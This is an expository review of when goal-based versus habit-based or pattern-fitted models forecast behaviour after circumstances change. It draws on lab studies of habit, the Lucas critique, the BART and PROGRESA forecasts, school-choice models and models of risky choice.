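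Their first theorem makes this a general test for changes that fix a variable at a known value. An observer can rule out a decision if and only if the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. If no alternative meets this condition, there are always two internal models that fit the data but rank the decisions differently.

Forecasts are firmer when the new condition was already common, because the record then covers more of the cases. Suppose 90% of the patients had already had that level of blood pressure, with the same recovery rates. At least 90% of all patients would then recover with treatment B, and at most 55% with treatment A (half of the 90%, plus all of the other 10%), so the observer could rule out A. With these recovery rates, the observer could rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of the patients had already had that level.

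Weaker assumptions make the forecast less certain. In the original example, the worst case for B falls 40 percentage points short of the best case for A. If the system's beliefs about the familiar setting may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the gap grows to 55 points. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, no amount of data can rule out either treatment. The same is true if the system pursues some goal of its own and the observer doesn't know how that goal relates to recovery. This last case matters for forecasts about people, since we can see what they choose but rarely how much they value the outcome.

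These ranges are worst cases, and they allow for beliefs that no doctor would take seriously. Observers can narrow the ranges if they know something about how blood pressure affects recovery and can assume that the system knows it too. They can also narrow them if they have watched the system in experiments that fixed some of the relevant variables.

### Would Anna have taken the train?

Saying what one particular person would have done is harder still. Suppose 50% of a town's commuters take the train when the fare is £2 and 30% when it is £3. Anna took it on Monday, when the fare was £2. Would she have taken it on Tuesday if the fare had gone up to £3 that morning?

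Suppose first that tastes are stable, so each commuter has a fixed top price. Half of commuters have a top price of at least £2, and 30% have one of at least £3. Anna is in the half who will pay £2, and 30 of every 50 people in that half will also pay £3, so the chance that she would have taken the train at £3 is 60%.

Now suppose that each commuter's top price depends only on their mood that day, which is unrelated to their mood on any other day. Knowing that Anna travelled on Monday then doesn't help us predict whether she will travel on Tuesday, and her chance is 30%, the same as anyone else's. Both models forecast the same total number of passengers at each fare, so the train company could collect ticket totals for years without learning which is right.

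Records of individuals' trips, such as travel-card data, could distinguish the models. After a fare rise on Tuesday, 60% of Monday's passengers would travel again if tastes were stable, and 30% if moods were new each day.

Even travel cards can't show whether Anna would have taken Monday's train at £3, just as no receipt could show whether Maria would have bought Tuesday's soup at £8. To answer that, we keep everything else about Monday the same, including Anna's mood. Both models now give a 60% chance that she would have travelled, because all we know is that her top price that morning was at least £2. But both assume that a higher fare never attracts anyone. Some commuters may hate crowds and travel only at £3, when the train is emptier. If everyone who travels at £3 were like this, Anna would not have travelled at £3, because she travelled at £2. The totals therefore allow any answer from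 0% to 60%.

For some questions about individuals, past behaviour doesn't narrow the range of possible answers. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI system believes its decision would have turned out equally well for a person if that person had been of a different sex or race. They prove that, whatever the system's recorded behaviour, the expected result in that imagined case could lie anywhere from the worst possible to the best.

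## When circumstances change, do people replan or keep their habits?

To find out whether people replan or act from habit, researchers have to see what people do when something changes. In the laboratory, they usually make a reward worthless or change the way to reach it. Outside the laboratory, they look for people whose surroundings have changed for some other reason.

### Making a reward worthless

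*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard laboratory test of habit, called outcome devaluation, which began with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, researchers make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses. No pellets arrive during this test, because a rat that got one and disliked it could learn from that alone to stop pressing. To press less from the start, the rat must know that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them.

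After moderate training, rats press less for pellets they no longer want, as a goal-based model predicts. After extensive training, they keep pressing, even though they learned the same action for the same reward.

By 2018, only one published experiment had found that longer training makes people more inclined to keep working for a reward they no longer want. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people for either one day or three to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat as much as they wanted of one snack. The three-day group was more inclined to keep pressing for that snack.

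De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect of longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. A square on the left or right of the screen signalled a shock to the wrist on that side, which they could prevent by pressing the pedal on the same side. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Pressing the pedal on that side was now pointless, but the students with more practice were no more likely to keep doing it. Longer training also made no difference when a loud noise replaced the shocks, in a task with rewards, or in two repetitions of the snack experiment. The groups were large enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the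 original one.

These failures don't show that people lack habits. Thirty-three presses are little practice compared with years of commuting, and being told that the shocks have stopped invites people to think about what they are doing. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the tests may not be sensitive to how long people have trained. They also point out that someone may keep pressing because they have a strong habit or because they are poor at acting on their goals, and the usual tests can't distinguish these explanations.

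Later researchers had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the training into a game on people's phones, and longer training did make players less sensitive to devaluation. But the more engaged players, who had trained more and won more, were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value. A modeller therefore can't work out how habitual an action is from the number of repetitions alone. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a method that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from the first version and 30% from a later one, and they had not yet tested whether the responses are related to people's everyday habits.

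### Planning, or repeating what paid off

Another experiment, the two-step task, tests a goal-based model against a simple mechanistic one. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task. A player first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and the other has the reverse odds. On either screen the player chooses again and either wins or doesn't. The chances of winning drift over time, so the player has to keep learning.

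Suppose a player picks the symbol that usually leads to pink, but lands on blue and wins. Someone who repeats winning choices will pick the same symbol again. A planner will switch, because the other symbol leads to blue 70% of the time. If the player had lost on blue, the planner would pick the same symbol again and the person who repeats winning choices would switch. When the symbol leads to pink as usual, both strategies lead to the same choice, so they differ only after an unusual outcome. Researchers call the planner's strategy model-based, because it uses a model of where each symbol leads, and the other strategy model-free.

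Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both replanning and habit, so a model of either one alone would get some choices wrong. The balance between the two may be different in other situations. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that players of the original game gained little by planning, and people may plan more when they gain more from it.

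Repeating what was rewarded is also different from having a habit, because a model-free learner gives up an action after it goes unrewarded a few times. In an exploratory analysis of the phone game data, people who relied more on model-free learning were actually more likely to respond to devaluation. A person's score on the two-step task may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they would keep buying soup after its price doubled.

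### Changed rewards and changed paths

People could also save effort by storing part of a plan. Suppose a building has two doors. The left door opens onto corridor A, which leads to a red room with a £10 prize. The right door opens onto corridor B, which leads to a blue room with a £1 prize. After a few visits, someone could remember only that the left door is worth £10, or they could remember which room each door leads to and recall each room's prize separately.

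The second method is called the successor representation. It calculates the value V of a situation s as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in situation s′. M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the person expects when starting from s and behaving as usual, with later visits counting for less. If we ignore that discount, M is 1 for the left door and the red room, and 0 for the left door and the blue room. The left door is therefore worth 1 × £10 + 0 × £1 = £10.

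Now someone takes the visitor straight to the corridors, without going through the doors, and the visitor discovers either that the prizes have swapped rooms or that the corridors have swapped destinations. In both cases the right-hand door now leads to £10. Which door will the visitor choose next time?

| How the visitor chooses | Prizes swapped | Corridors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the whole route afresh | Right | Right |
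| Stores which room each door leads to | Right | Left |
| Stores only what each door is worth | Left | Left |

If the prizes swap, a visitor who uses the successor representation changes two values of R and immediately gets the right answer. If the corridors swap, the visitor learns where each corridor now leads, but the stored prediction for the left door is still the red room until the visitor uses that door again.

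*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experimental version of this test. Participants see two sequences of three items, and each sequence ends in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final items swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting items.

In two studies of human behaviour, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017, *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*) found that people adjusted more flexibly to changed rewards than to changed sequences, as the successor representation predicts. The researchers describe this as a subtler kind of habit, in which people still pursue their goals but rely on old predictions about where their actions lead.

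A goal-based model with an up-to-date map would miss this. When a council diverts a street, the model would predict that drivers immediately choose the new best route, but some drivers may need to experience the diversion first. It is hard to say how many trips that takes because, as *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes, researchers don't yet know how people acquire these stored predictions. Economists who tried to forecast firms' behaviour from past choices also found that changes in where actions lead were the difficult case, but their problem was a lack of information about the firms' payoffs. A forecast of drivers' behaviour can be wrong even if the modeller knows everything about their goals.

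### Past behaviour and intentions

Outside the laboratory, researchers can ask people what they intend to do and check whether they do it. *Habit and intention in everyday life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) combined 64 studies that used people's past behaviour to predict their intentions or later behaviour. An intention is only part of what a goal-based model would use, and past frequency is a very simple pattern-fitted predictor, so this was not a comparison of complete models.

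For their main comparison, Ouellette and Wood used two groups of studies. Eight covered things people can do every day or week in stable surroundings, such as wearing a seat belt, attending class or drinking milk. Six covered things people do once or twice a year in less stable surroundings, such as voting, giving blood or getting a flu shot. They estimated how much each predictor contributed when the other stayed the same.

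| | Weight of past behaviour | Weight of intention |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly, stable surroundings | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Once or twice a year, unstable surroundings | 0.12 | 0.62 |

A weight of 0.45 means that when past behaviour is one standard deviation higher, later behaviour is 0.45 standard deviations higher on average.

So past behaviour predicted frequent behaviour better than intentions did, while the reverse was true for rare behaviour. Frequent behaviour also tended to take place in stable surroundings, so we can't tell from these studies whether frequency or stability mattered more. For frequent behaviour, past behaviour and intentions correlated at 0.70, so relatively few people intended something very different from what they usually did. Ouellette and Wood also left out studies in which researchers had tried to change people's behaviour, so a person who sensibly made the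 same choice every day would look much like a person with a habit.

### Students who changed university

In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) studied what happens when surroundings change by questioning 115 students about a month before the students transferred to Texas A&M University and again a month after classes began. The students reported how often they exercised, watched television and read a newspaper, how much they intended to do each activity, and where and with whom they did it. The researchers counted a habit as strong if a student had done the activity often and in a stable setting at the old university.

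If a habit depends on familiar cues, it should weaken when those cues disappear, and intentions should then matter more. Three of the analyses showed this full pattern. The table shows how much more often students did something, roughly in standard deviations, for each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale.

| Activity, and what might have changed | Strong habit, little change | Strong habit, more change | Weak habit, little change | Weak habit, more change |
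|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise: the circumstances overall, as students saw them | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Television: the location | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper: whether roommates read one | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Students with strong habits did much the same as before when their surroundings were familiar, whatever they intended. When their surroundings changed, their intentions predicted their behaviour at least as well as the intentions of students with weak habits predicted theirs. A goal-based model would therefore have predicted the students with strong habits better after the move than before it, if it used their new intentions.

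The students' intentions shifted after the move, but that alone probably does not explain why their behaviour changed. Intentions shifted about as much among students with weak habits as among those with strong habits, yet the behaviour of students with weak habits changed less. Wood and colleagues also found no consistent sign that students who wanted to break a habit had chosen surroundings that would help them do so.

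The evidence is still limited. Of the 12 analyses, which covered four kinds of change for each activity, four more showed habits weakening when the surroundings changed, though one result was only marginally significant. The other five showed neither pattern. Students also chose many of their new surroundings, and someone who had stopped exercising might describe the circumstances as more different because they had stopped.

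### After the Underground strike

A strike is a cleaner test, because passengers don't choose when it happens. The London Underground strike was followed by lasting changes of route, which neither of the simplest models predicts. If passengers had known every travel time and always replanned, they would have gone back to their old routes, which would still have been the best. If they had acted purely from habit, they should also have gone back once their station reopened.

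A goal-based model can explain the lasting changes if it lets passengers be wrong about their options. A passenger who discovers during the strike that another line is ten minutes faster has a reason to stay with it. The distorted Underground map could be one source of such mistakes. *The benefits of forced experimentation* concludes that the time and effort of searching for a better route probably don't fully explain why passengers had used poor ones. The 2015 version of the study suggests that people experiment too little in normal times. A forecaster would therefore need to model how people come to try new routes, as well as what they want and believe. The lasting changes also don't rule out habit, since a few days on another route could have weakened the old routine while teaching passengers about the new one.

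### Which changes make people think again?

We can most safely predict that people will replan when a change makes their usual action impossible. A passenger whose station closes has to do something else, even if they use a misleading map to decide what. When the old action is still possible but its familiar cues disappear, as they did for some of the transfer students, intentions seem to matter more, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one study with mixed results.

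Responses to a changed payoff are harder to predict. In the laboratory, people adjust quite well to new rewards, and most attempts to prevent this through long training have failed. Yet the transfer students with strong habits and familiar surroundings paid little attention even to their own intentions. Laboratory participants know that something has changed and have practised for days at most, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what a shopper does when the price of a product she has bought for years goes up. None of these experiments changed a payoff for people with habits built up over years, so we can't infer from them how many would notice the change and still carry on as before.

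Laboratory evidence suggests that people adapt less readily when their actions start leading somewhere new than when rewards change, at least until they have gone through the whole sequence again.

### Do people expect habits in others?

People predicting what others will do face the same choice between models. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which someone travelled between work and home by the shortest available route, either twice or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Most participants expected the traveller to replan and take it, though the share was somewhat lower among those who had seen eight trips (86%) than among those who had seen two (94%).

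Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which most people, after nine repetitions, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

In a follow-up, 51 participants read that a commuter called Bob might have formed a habit, and estimated how likely he was to ignore the shortcut after different numbers of trips. Their estimates rose with the number of trips but levelled off at about 50%. When another 33 participants answered similar questions without any mention of habit, the number of trips did not significantly affect their estimates.

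Participants were much more inclined to expect habits when the action was turning a door knob. They read about a man starting a new job whose employer had warned him that his office door would jam if he turned the knob anticlockwise. On a scale from 0 (certainly anticlockwise) to 100 (certainly clockwise), the average prediction was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. So people expected him to turn the knob anticlockwise out of habit, even though he knew it would jam the door. They expected this even more when he was in a hurry or distracted.

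Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may associate finding a route with planning and turning a knob with habit, or that short actions seem easier to do out of habit. They had no data on what people would do in either situation, so they could not say whether participants expected habits too rarely in finding a route or too often in turning a knob.

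## How well have goal-based models forecast the effects of real policies?

Governments often need to forecast a policy's effects before they have any evidence from it. For example, a transport authority has to decide how many trains to buy before anyone has ridden them. Since the 1940s, many economists have made such forecasts by modelling what people want and can afford. In a few cases, researchers have compared these forecasts with what people then did.

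### Haavelmo's car

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the economist Trygve Haavelmo set out the classic argument against relying on past patterns. He imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The records might be accurate enough to drive the car at a chosen speed, but they could become useless as soon as any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo said such a relationship has little "autonomy" because it depends on many other things staying the same. The laws of friction have much more autonomy because they still describe one part of the car when the others change.

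Haavelmo also explained why past data can make the world look simpler than it is. A factor that could change behaviour a great deal may hardly vary in the records, as with the price of Maria's soup before the canteen doubled it. A model that leaves out such a factor can still predict well until the factor changes.

In Haavelmo's account, people's preferences and the conditions they face together determine their best decision. The car example supports modelling the mechanism behind people's behaviour, whatever it turns out to be, but doesn't show that Haavelmo's account of it is right. Economists who use goal-based models also assume that preferences stay the same when policy changes. If habits are more stable than preferences, the same argument favours modelling habits. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relationships took intuition and factual knowledge, and that any set of them might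 follow from a more basic set.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The large statistical models of the time implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued that the relationship between inflation and unemployment would shift once a government tried to exploit it.

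Suppose a baker sees the price of bread rise. If people want more bread, she should bake more, but if all prices are rising, she gains nothing by it. At first she can't tell which is happening, so she assumes it is a bit of both and bakes a little more. In Lucas's model, sellers throughout the economy do this, which gives

output above normal = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here β is how strongly sellers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market.

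Suppose θβ is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist looking at past records will find that each extra point of inflation goes with an extra 0.5% of output, and may forecast that permanent inflation of 4% will permanently raise output by 1%. But once sellers expect 4%, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to normal.

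The new policy can also change θ, which Lucas calculated as

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of prices in individual markets relative to the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two are equal, θ is 1/2. If the policy triples σ², θ falls to 1/4, because sellers now attribute more of any price rise to general inflation. Each surprise then has half as much effect on output as before.

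According to the Lucas critique, the equations in a forecasting model summarise people's best decisions, which depend partly on what people expect. A new policy changes what they should expect and therefore changes the equations. Even if people's goals stay the same, a goal-based model will forecast badly if it doesn't update their expectations.

Despite his critique, Lucas thought the existing models made good short-term forecasts and would make better ones. He also thought economists could forecast responses to a new policy only if people understood it. He doubted that any conceivable model could predict how people would respond to a series of unannounced government decisions. He gave the example of a tax credit for investment that the United States introduced in 1962. To assess its effect accurately, an economist would need to know how companies expected the government to use such credits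 in future, which might be impossible to work out because the policy was so new.

Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's critique also applies to the method of evaluating policy that he and Thomas Sargent recommended. If people already expect governments to change their rules from time to time, a modeller can't treat a new rule as something nobody had considered. Grossman proposed modelling the policymakers' choices as well. Keynesian economists doubted whether the critique explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s. Lucas had shown that economic relationships can shift when policy does, but evidence is needed to determine how far they shift in a particular case.

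### A new railway in San Francisco

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building an electric railway called BART. Transport planners usually forecast travel with a gravity model, which divides a city into zones and assumes that more people travel between zones that are large and a short journey apart. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that getting a useful answer about a new railway from such a model was very hard.

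Daniel McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers before the BART railway opened. They used a version of the exponential choice formula to model how people chose between ways of travelling. In this version, each option's utility depends on features such as the waiting time and the number of blocks to a bus stop. The team could add BART to the model before anyone had used it, because they could describe a BART journey by its features too. They interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

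| Way of travelling to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART had also expected total ridership to reach 258,500 in 1975, but the actual figure was 131,400.

The forecast for BART was almost exactly right, but the one for driving alone was off by four percentage points, so the BART forecast was probably accurate partly by luck. McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running.

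The choice formula itself may have contributed to the error about buses. Its simplest form implies that a new option takes the same fraction of people from every existing one. If 80% of commuters drive, 20% take the bus and a new railway attracts 10% of all commuters, the formula predicts that 72% will drive and 18% will take the bus. But if the railway attracts only bus passengers, 80% will still drive and only 10% will take the bus.

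The official forecast was also a weak benchmark. McFadden says it was only loosely based on a gravity model and partly reflected enthusiasm for the project. The comparison therefore can't show how well a careful statistical forecast would have done, and no one tested a model of commuters' habits.

McFadden explains why a goal-based model might work even if it describes people's thinking wrongly. He accepts that people often misjudge their options, but argues that they learn rules that keep their choices close to their own interests. For example, a traveller who knows that maps can mislead adds up the distances instead of judging them by eye. Goal-based models should therefore work best where people have had the chance to discover their mistakes. Many London commuters apparently hadn't, since they found better routes during a strike.

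### A school grant in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. It ran part of this as an experiment, in which 320 randomly chosen villages received the payments and 186 did not. Payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income, and more than three quarters of that depended on schooling.

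Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect of the grants using only families that had not received them, which meant families in the 186 villages and those in the other villages before payments began. In their model, parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. Parents value their children's education, but also the time children spend at home and what a child's wages can buy.

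None of these families had ever been paid to send a child to school, but children's wages varied, and a family gives up that wage when the child goes to school. Suppose parents earn 1,000 pesos a month and their child could earn 300. The family has 1,000 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. A grant of 200 pesos for attending school raises the first figure to 1,200. A family whose parents earn 1,200 pesos and whose child could earn 100 faces the same choice without a grant. If families care only about how much money they have, not where it comes from, a modeller can use the second family's behaviour to predict how the first will respond to the grant.

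A pattern-fitted model trained on the same records would not necessarily treat the two families alike, because those records include no grants. Todd and Wolpin did not test a simpler statistical forecast, arguing that one wasn't feasible because the data contained no relevant variation in policy.

Todd and Wolpin (2006) report in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* that their model's predictions closely matched the results of the subsidy experiment.

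The forecast depended on assuming that parents treat a peso of grant money like a peso of a child's wages. This may be wrong, for example if parents feel that wages belong partly to the child. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago dropped this assumption in their model of the programme, but this required data from families that had received the grants, which a forecaster would not have had before the programme began.

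The test also assumed that families in the 186 villages did not expect to receive grants later, because expecting them might have led families to change their plans in advance. Todd and Wolpin found no strong sign of this, since their model fitted the families' behaviour about equally well before and after payments began elsewhere.

They then used the model to forecast the effects of other policies, including doubling the grants, paying a bonus only for finishing junior secondary school, and giving families money with no conditions. They also found a schedule of grants that, according to the model, would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment tested only the grants the government paid, so it provides less direct support for these forecasts.

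### Paying people a little more

Researchers can change payments much more easily in an experiment than in a national programme. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared how hard people worked at a task under 18 treatments, some of which paid a piece rate, meaning a set amount for each unit of work.

They fitted a simple goal-based model, in which people keep working until more effort is no longer worth the reward, to the results for no piece rate, 1 cent and 10 cents. The model predicted performance very well at two rates not used to fit it, 4 cents and 0.1 cents. The lower rate was the harder test because some psychologists and economists think that a very small payment can make people work less than no payment at all, by spoiling their wish to do the task well. People offered 0.1 cents did about 24% more than those offered no piece rate.

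| Piece rate | Performance, with no piece rate as 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 124 |
| 1 cent | 133 |
| 10 cents | 142 |

DellaVigna and Pope also asked 208 experts to predict the results. A sizeable share wrongly expected payment to reduce effort, and the goal-based model was more accurate than these experts on that point.

But a simple curve could have predicted the results about as well as the model. In the table, each tenfold increase in payment raises performance by about 7%. Extending this pattern from the results for 1 cent and 10 cents would have given a prediction of 124 for 0.1 cents, without a model of goals. A straight line through the same two results would have given 132. The results support the goal-based model over the idea that small payments put people off, but they don't show that it predicts better than a well-chosen curve.

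### Tests against simpler forecasts

A fairer test is to use a goal-based model and a statistical one to forecast the effect of the same change. Todd and Wolpin describe one by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), who studied a company whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the company offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Using only data from before the offer, the researchers forecast how many workers would leave. A model in which workers weigh up their future income predicted the effect better than a standard statistical formula.

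Keane and Wolpin (1997) had mixed results when they used the early careers of young American men to forecast their later jobs. The goal-based model was better at predicting who would do white-collar work, and the statistical model was better for blue-collar work. No particular policy had changed, so past patterns were more likely to continue.

In 2013, Boston considered several plans to change which schools a family could apply to. In *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, Pathak and Shi (2014) published forecasts from models of how families choose schools. They did this before the new system took effect so that they could later compare the forecasts with what happened and with simpler forecasts.

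The goal-based models did not consistently beat a much simpler rule of thumb. Pathak and Shi (2021) traced this mainly to wrong predictions about who would apply, in *How well do structural demand models work?* Suppose 60% of families in the north of a city and 20% in the south would put a certain school first. If 100 families are predicted to apply from each area, the forecast is that 80 will put the school first. If 60 actually apply from the north and 140 from the south, only 64 will. The forecast is then 25% too high, even though the model is right about what families in each area want.

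When Pathak and Shi gave the models the correct information about applicants, they consistently beat the simpler rule. This second comparison is a better test of whether families' preferences stayed the same, but a city making a real forecast wouldn't have this information, so the first comparison is a better guide to how useful the models would have been in practice. Pathak and Shi also refitted the models using choices made after the reform, and the models' accuracy did not significantly improve. This suggests that the models had already captured preferences that the reform did not change. Economists need to assume such stability when they use preferences in place of Haavelmo's laws of friction.

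### The dispute over assumptions

Economists call models like these structural because they are meant to describe the goals and constraints behind people's choices. Critics often object that the models rest on untestable assumptions. In the Mexican model, for example, the researchers had to choose mathematical forms for parents' preferences and for the random events that affect them. Many economists would rather find or run an experiment and measure a policy's effect directly. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke (2010) argued for better research design of this kind in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*.

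Todd and Wolpin accept much of the objection. They note that researchers often adjust a structural model until it fits the data, so a good fit to those data is weak evidence that the model is right. But they reply that statistical forecasts, such as one of soup sales at £8, have the same weaknesses when they go beyond the range of past policies.

Experiments test only a few versions of a policy, and a government may want to adopt one that nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin therefore suggest testing a model against an experiment and then using it to forecast the effects of other versions of the policy.

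A model that passes one test can still fail another. The three models of the invented firm agreed about a cash grant but not about a percentage subsidy, so an experiment with the grant could not have told them apart. A test is more useful if it changes the same thing the planned policy will change.

### Would anyone have published the failures?

Successful forecasts may be easier to publish than failed ones. A researcher whose model fails may also decide it contained a mistake and revise it until it works. Suppose 40 teams test their models and half of them succeed. If journals publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, readers will see 18 successes and 6 failures, and the models will seem to work three-quarters of the time.

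Publishing a forecast before the policy starts reduces this problem, because other people can check it whatever happens. Pathak and Shi did this in Boston and later published a mixed result. McFadden's team also made its forecast before BART opened. In Mexico, the experiment had already produced its results when Todd and Wolpin presented their model. They left those results out when they fitted the model, but knowing them may have influenced its design.

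The success in San Francisco may also make transport forecasting in general look more accurate than it is. According to ACCESS Magazine, few later rail forecasts for other American cities seem to have come close to actual ridership, even though McFadden's models had been published. The magazine doesn't report how many of those forecasters used his models.

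## Which models of risky choice carry over to new groups and new gambles?

Economists can test models of risky choice far more often than policy forecasts, which they can test only once or twice because cities rarely change their school admissions or open a new railway. A few numbers describe a gamble completely, and many laboratories have asked people the same kind of question about gambles. Researchers can therefore fit a model to one group of people or one set of gambles and check its predictions on dozens of others.

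The question is usually what sure payment a person would consider just as good as a gamble, such as a 50% chance of winning $100 and otherwise nothing. Economists call this payment the certainty equivalent.

### Two theories of the same gamble

Expected utility theory is a goal-based model. It assumes that people assign a utility to each sum of money, weight each utility by its probability, and prefer the gamble with the highest total. If a gamble pays z₁ with probability p and otherwise pays z₂, then

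value = p × v(z₁) + (1 − p) × v(z₂)

where v(z) is the utility of z dollars. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. For example, if v is the square root, the 50% chance of $100 has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A sure $25 also has a value of 5, so the certainty equivalent is $25.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to account for choices that expected utility theory gets wrong. It keeps the goal of gaining money but adds two systematic biases. People treat losses differently from gains, and they misjudge probabilities. A common form of cumulative prospect theory, a later version, replaces the probability p with a weight:

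w(p) = δ × p^γ / (δ × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When γ is below 1, people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. The other constant, δ, raises or lowers all the weights. The table shows each theory's predictions for three gambles. The expected utility column uses the square root. The prospect theory column uses γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, and assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount.

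| Gamble | Average payoff | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $100 | $1 | 1 cent | $9 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 99% chance of $100 | $99 | $98 | $91 |

The person in the last column would pay far too much for a lottery ticket and would give up $8 of average payoff to get rid of a 1% chance of winning nothing. Prospect theory is partly mechanistic because it includes these biases, but it doesn't describe the steps that lead someone to treat a 1% chance like a 9% one.

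### Forty-four groups of people

Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues compared both theories with pattern-fitted models in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. The newest version is a chapter of Wu's dissertation, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026). The researchers collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants, 30 of them from one study of 30 countries. The smallest group supplied 72 answers and the largest 8,906.

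One pattern-fitted model was a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees (Liang 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). Each tree sorts gambles with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gamble can lose money, and predicts the average answer for each resulting set. The forest averages its trees' predictions. The other pattern-fitted model, kernel regression, predicts mostly from people's answers about similar gambles.

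The researchers first tested each model on the group it came from, fitting it to nine-tenths of the answers and predicting the rest. Both pattern-fitted models beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times. So adding prospect theory's biases to expected utility theory removed most of its extra error.

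There may be little left for a better model to find in such data. People give different answers about the same gamble, so no model that knows only the gamble can predict every answer. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which takes this into account:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a naive prediction, such as the gamble's average payoff. If the baseline misses by $10, a theory by $5 and the best possible prediction by $4, the theory achieves $5 of the possible $6 improvement, so its completeness is 5/6, or 83%. When many people have answered about each gamble, researchers can estimate the lowest possible error using a table of the average answer for every gamble. Liang reports that economic models came close to 100% completeness in several datasets, including one on gambles with two prizes. But the table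 can't predict answers for a gamble that isn't in it, and completeness doesn't measure how well a theory predicts answers for new gambles.

### Moving a model to another group

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another group's answers, for every possible pairing. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the best that any of their models could do:

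transfer shortfall = error of the transferred model / lowest error of any model fitted to the new group

Earlier versions of the paper call this the normalized transfer error. For example, if a transferred model has an error of $6 and the best model fitted to the new group has an error of $4, the shortfall is 6/4, or 1.5.

Excluding the lowest and highest 5% of pairings, the shortfall ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the forest's failures were much worse. In direct comparisons, the forest's error was sometimes far higher than prospect theory's and rarely far lower.

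If a new pair of groups comes from the same sort of studies as these 44, each range has at least an 86% chance of containing its shortfall. Because new groups might differ systematically from the old ones, the researchers also weighted the 44 groups unequally, choosing the weights that made each model do worst. However much they let the weights vary, the upper limit for prospect theory was never higher than the forest's.

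It is less clear whether the biases in prospect theory help it transfer. Models with more adjustable constants generally lost more accuracy compared with versions refitted to the new group. By that measure, expected utility theory, with one constant, did better than the full version of prospect theory, with four. But a crude model can lose little accuracy because it was never very accurate.

### New people or new gambles?

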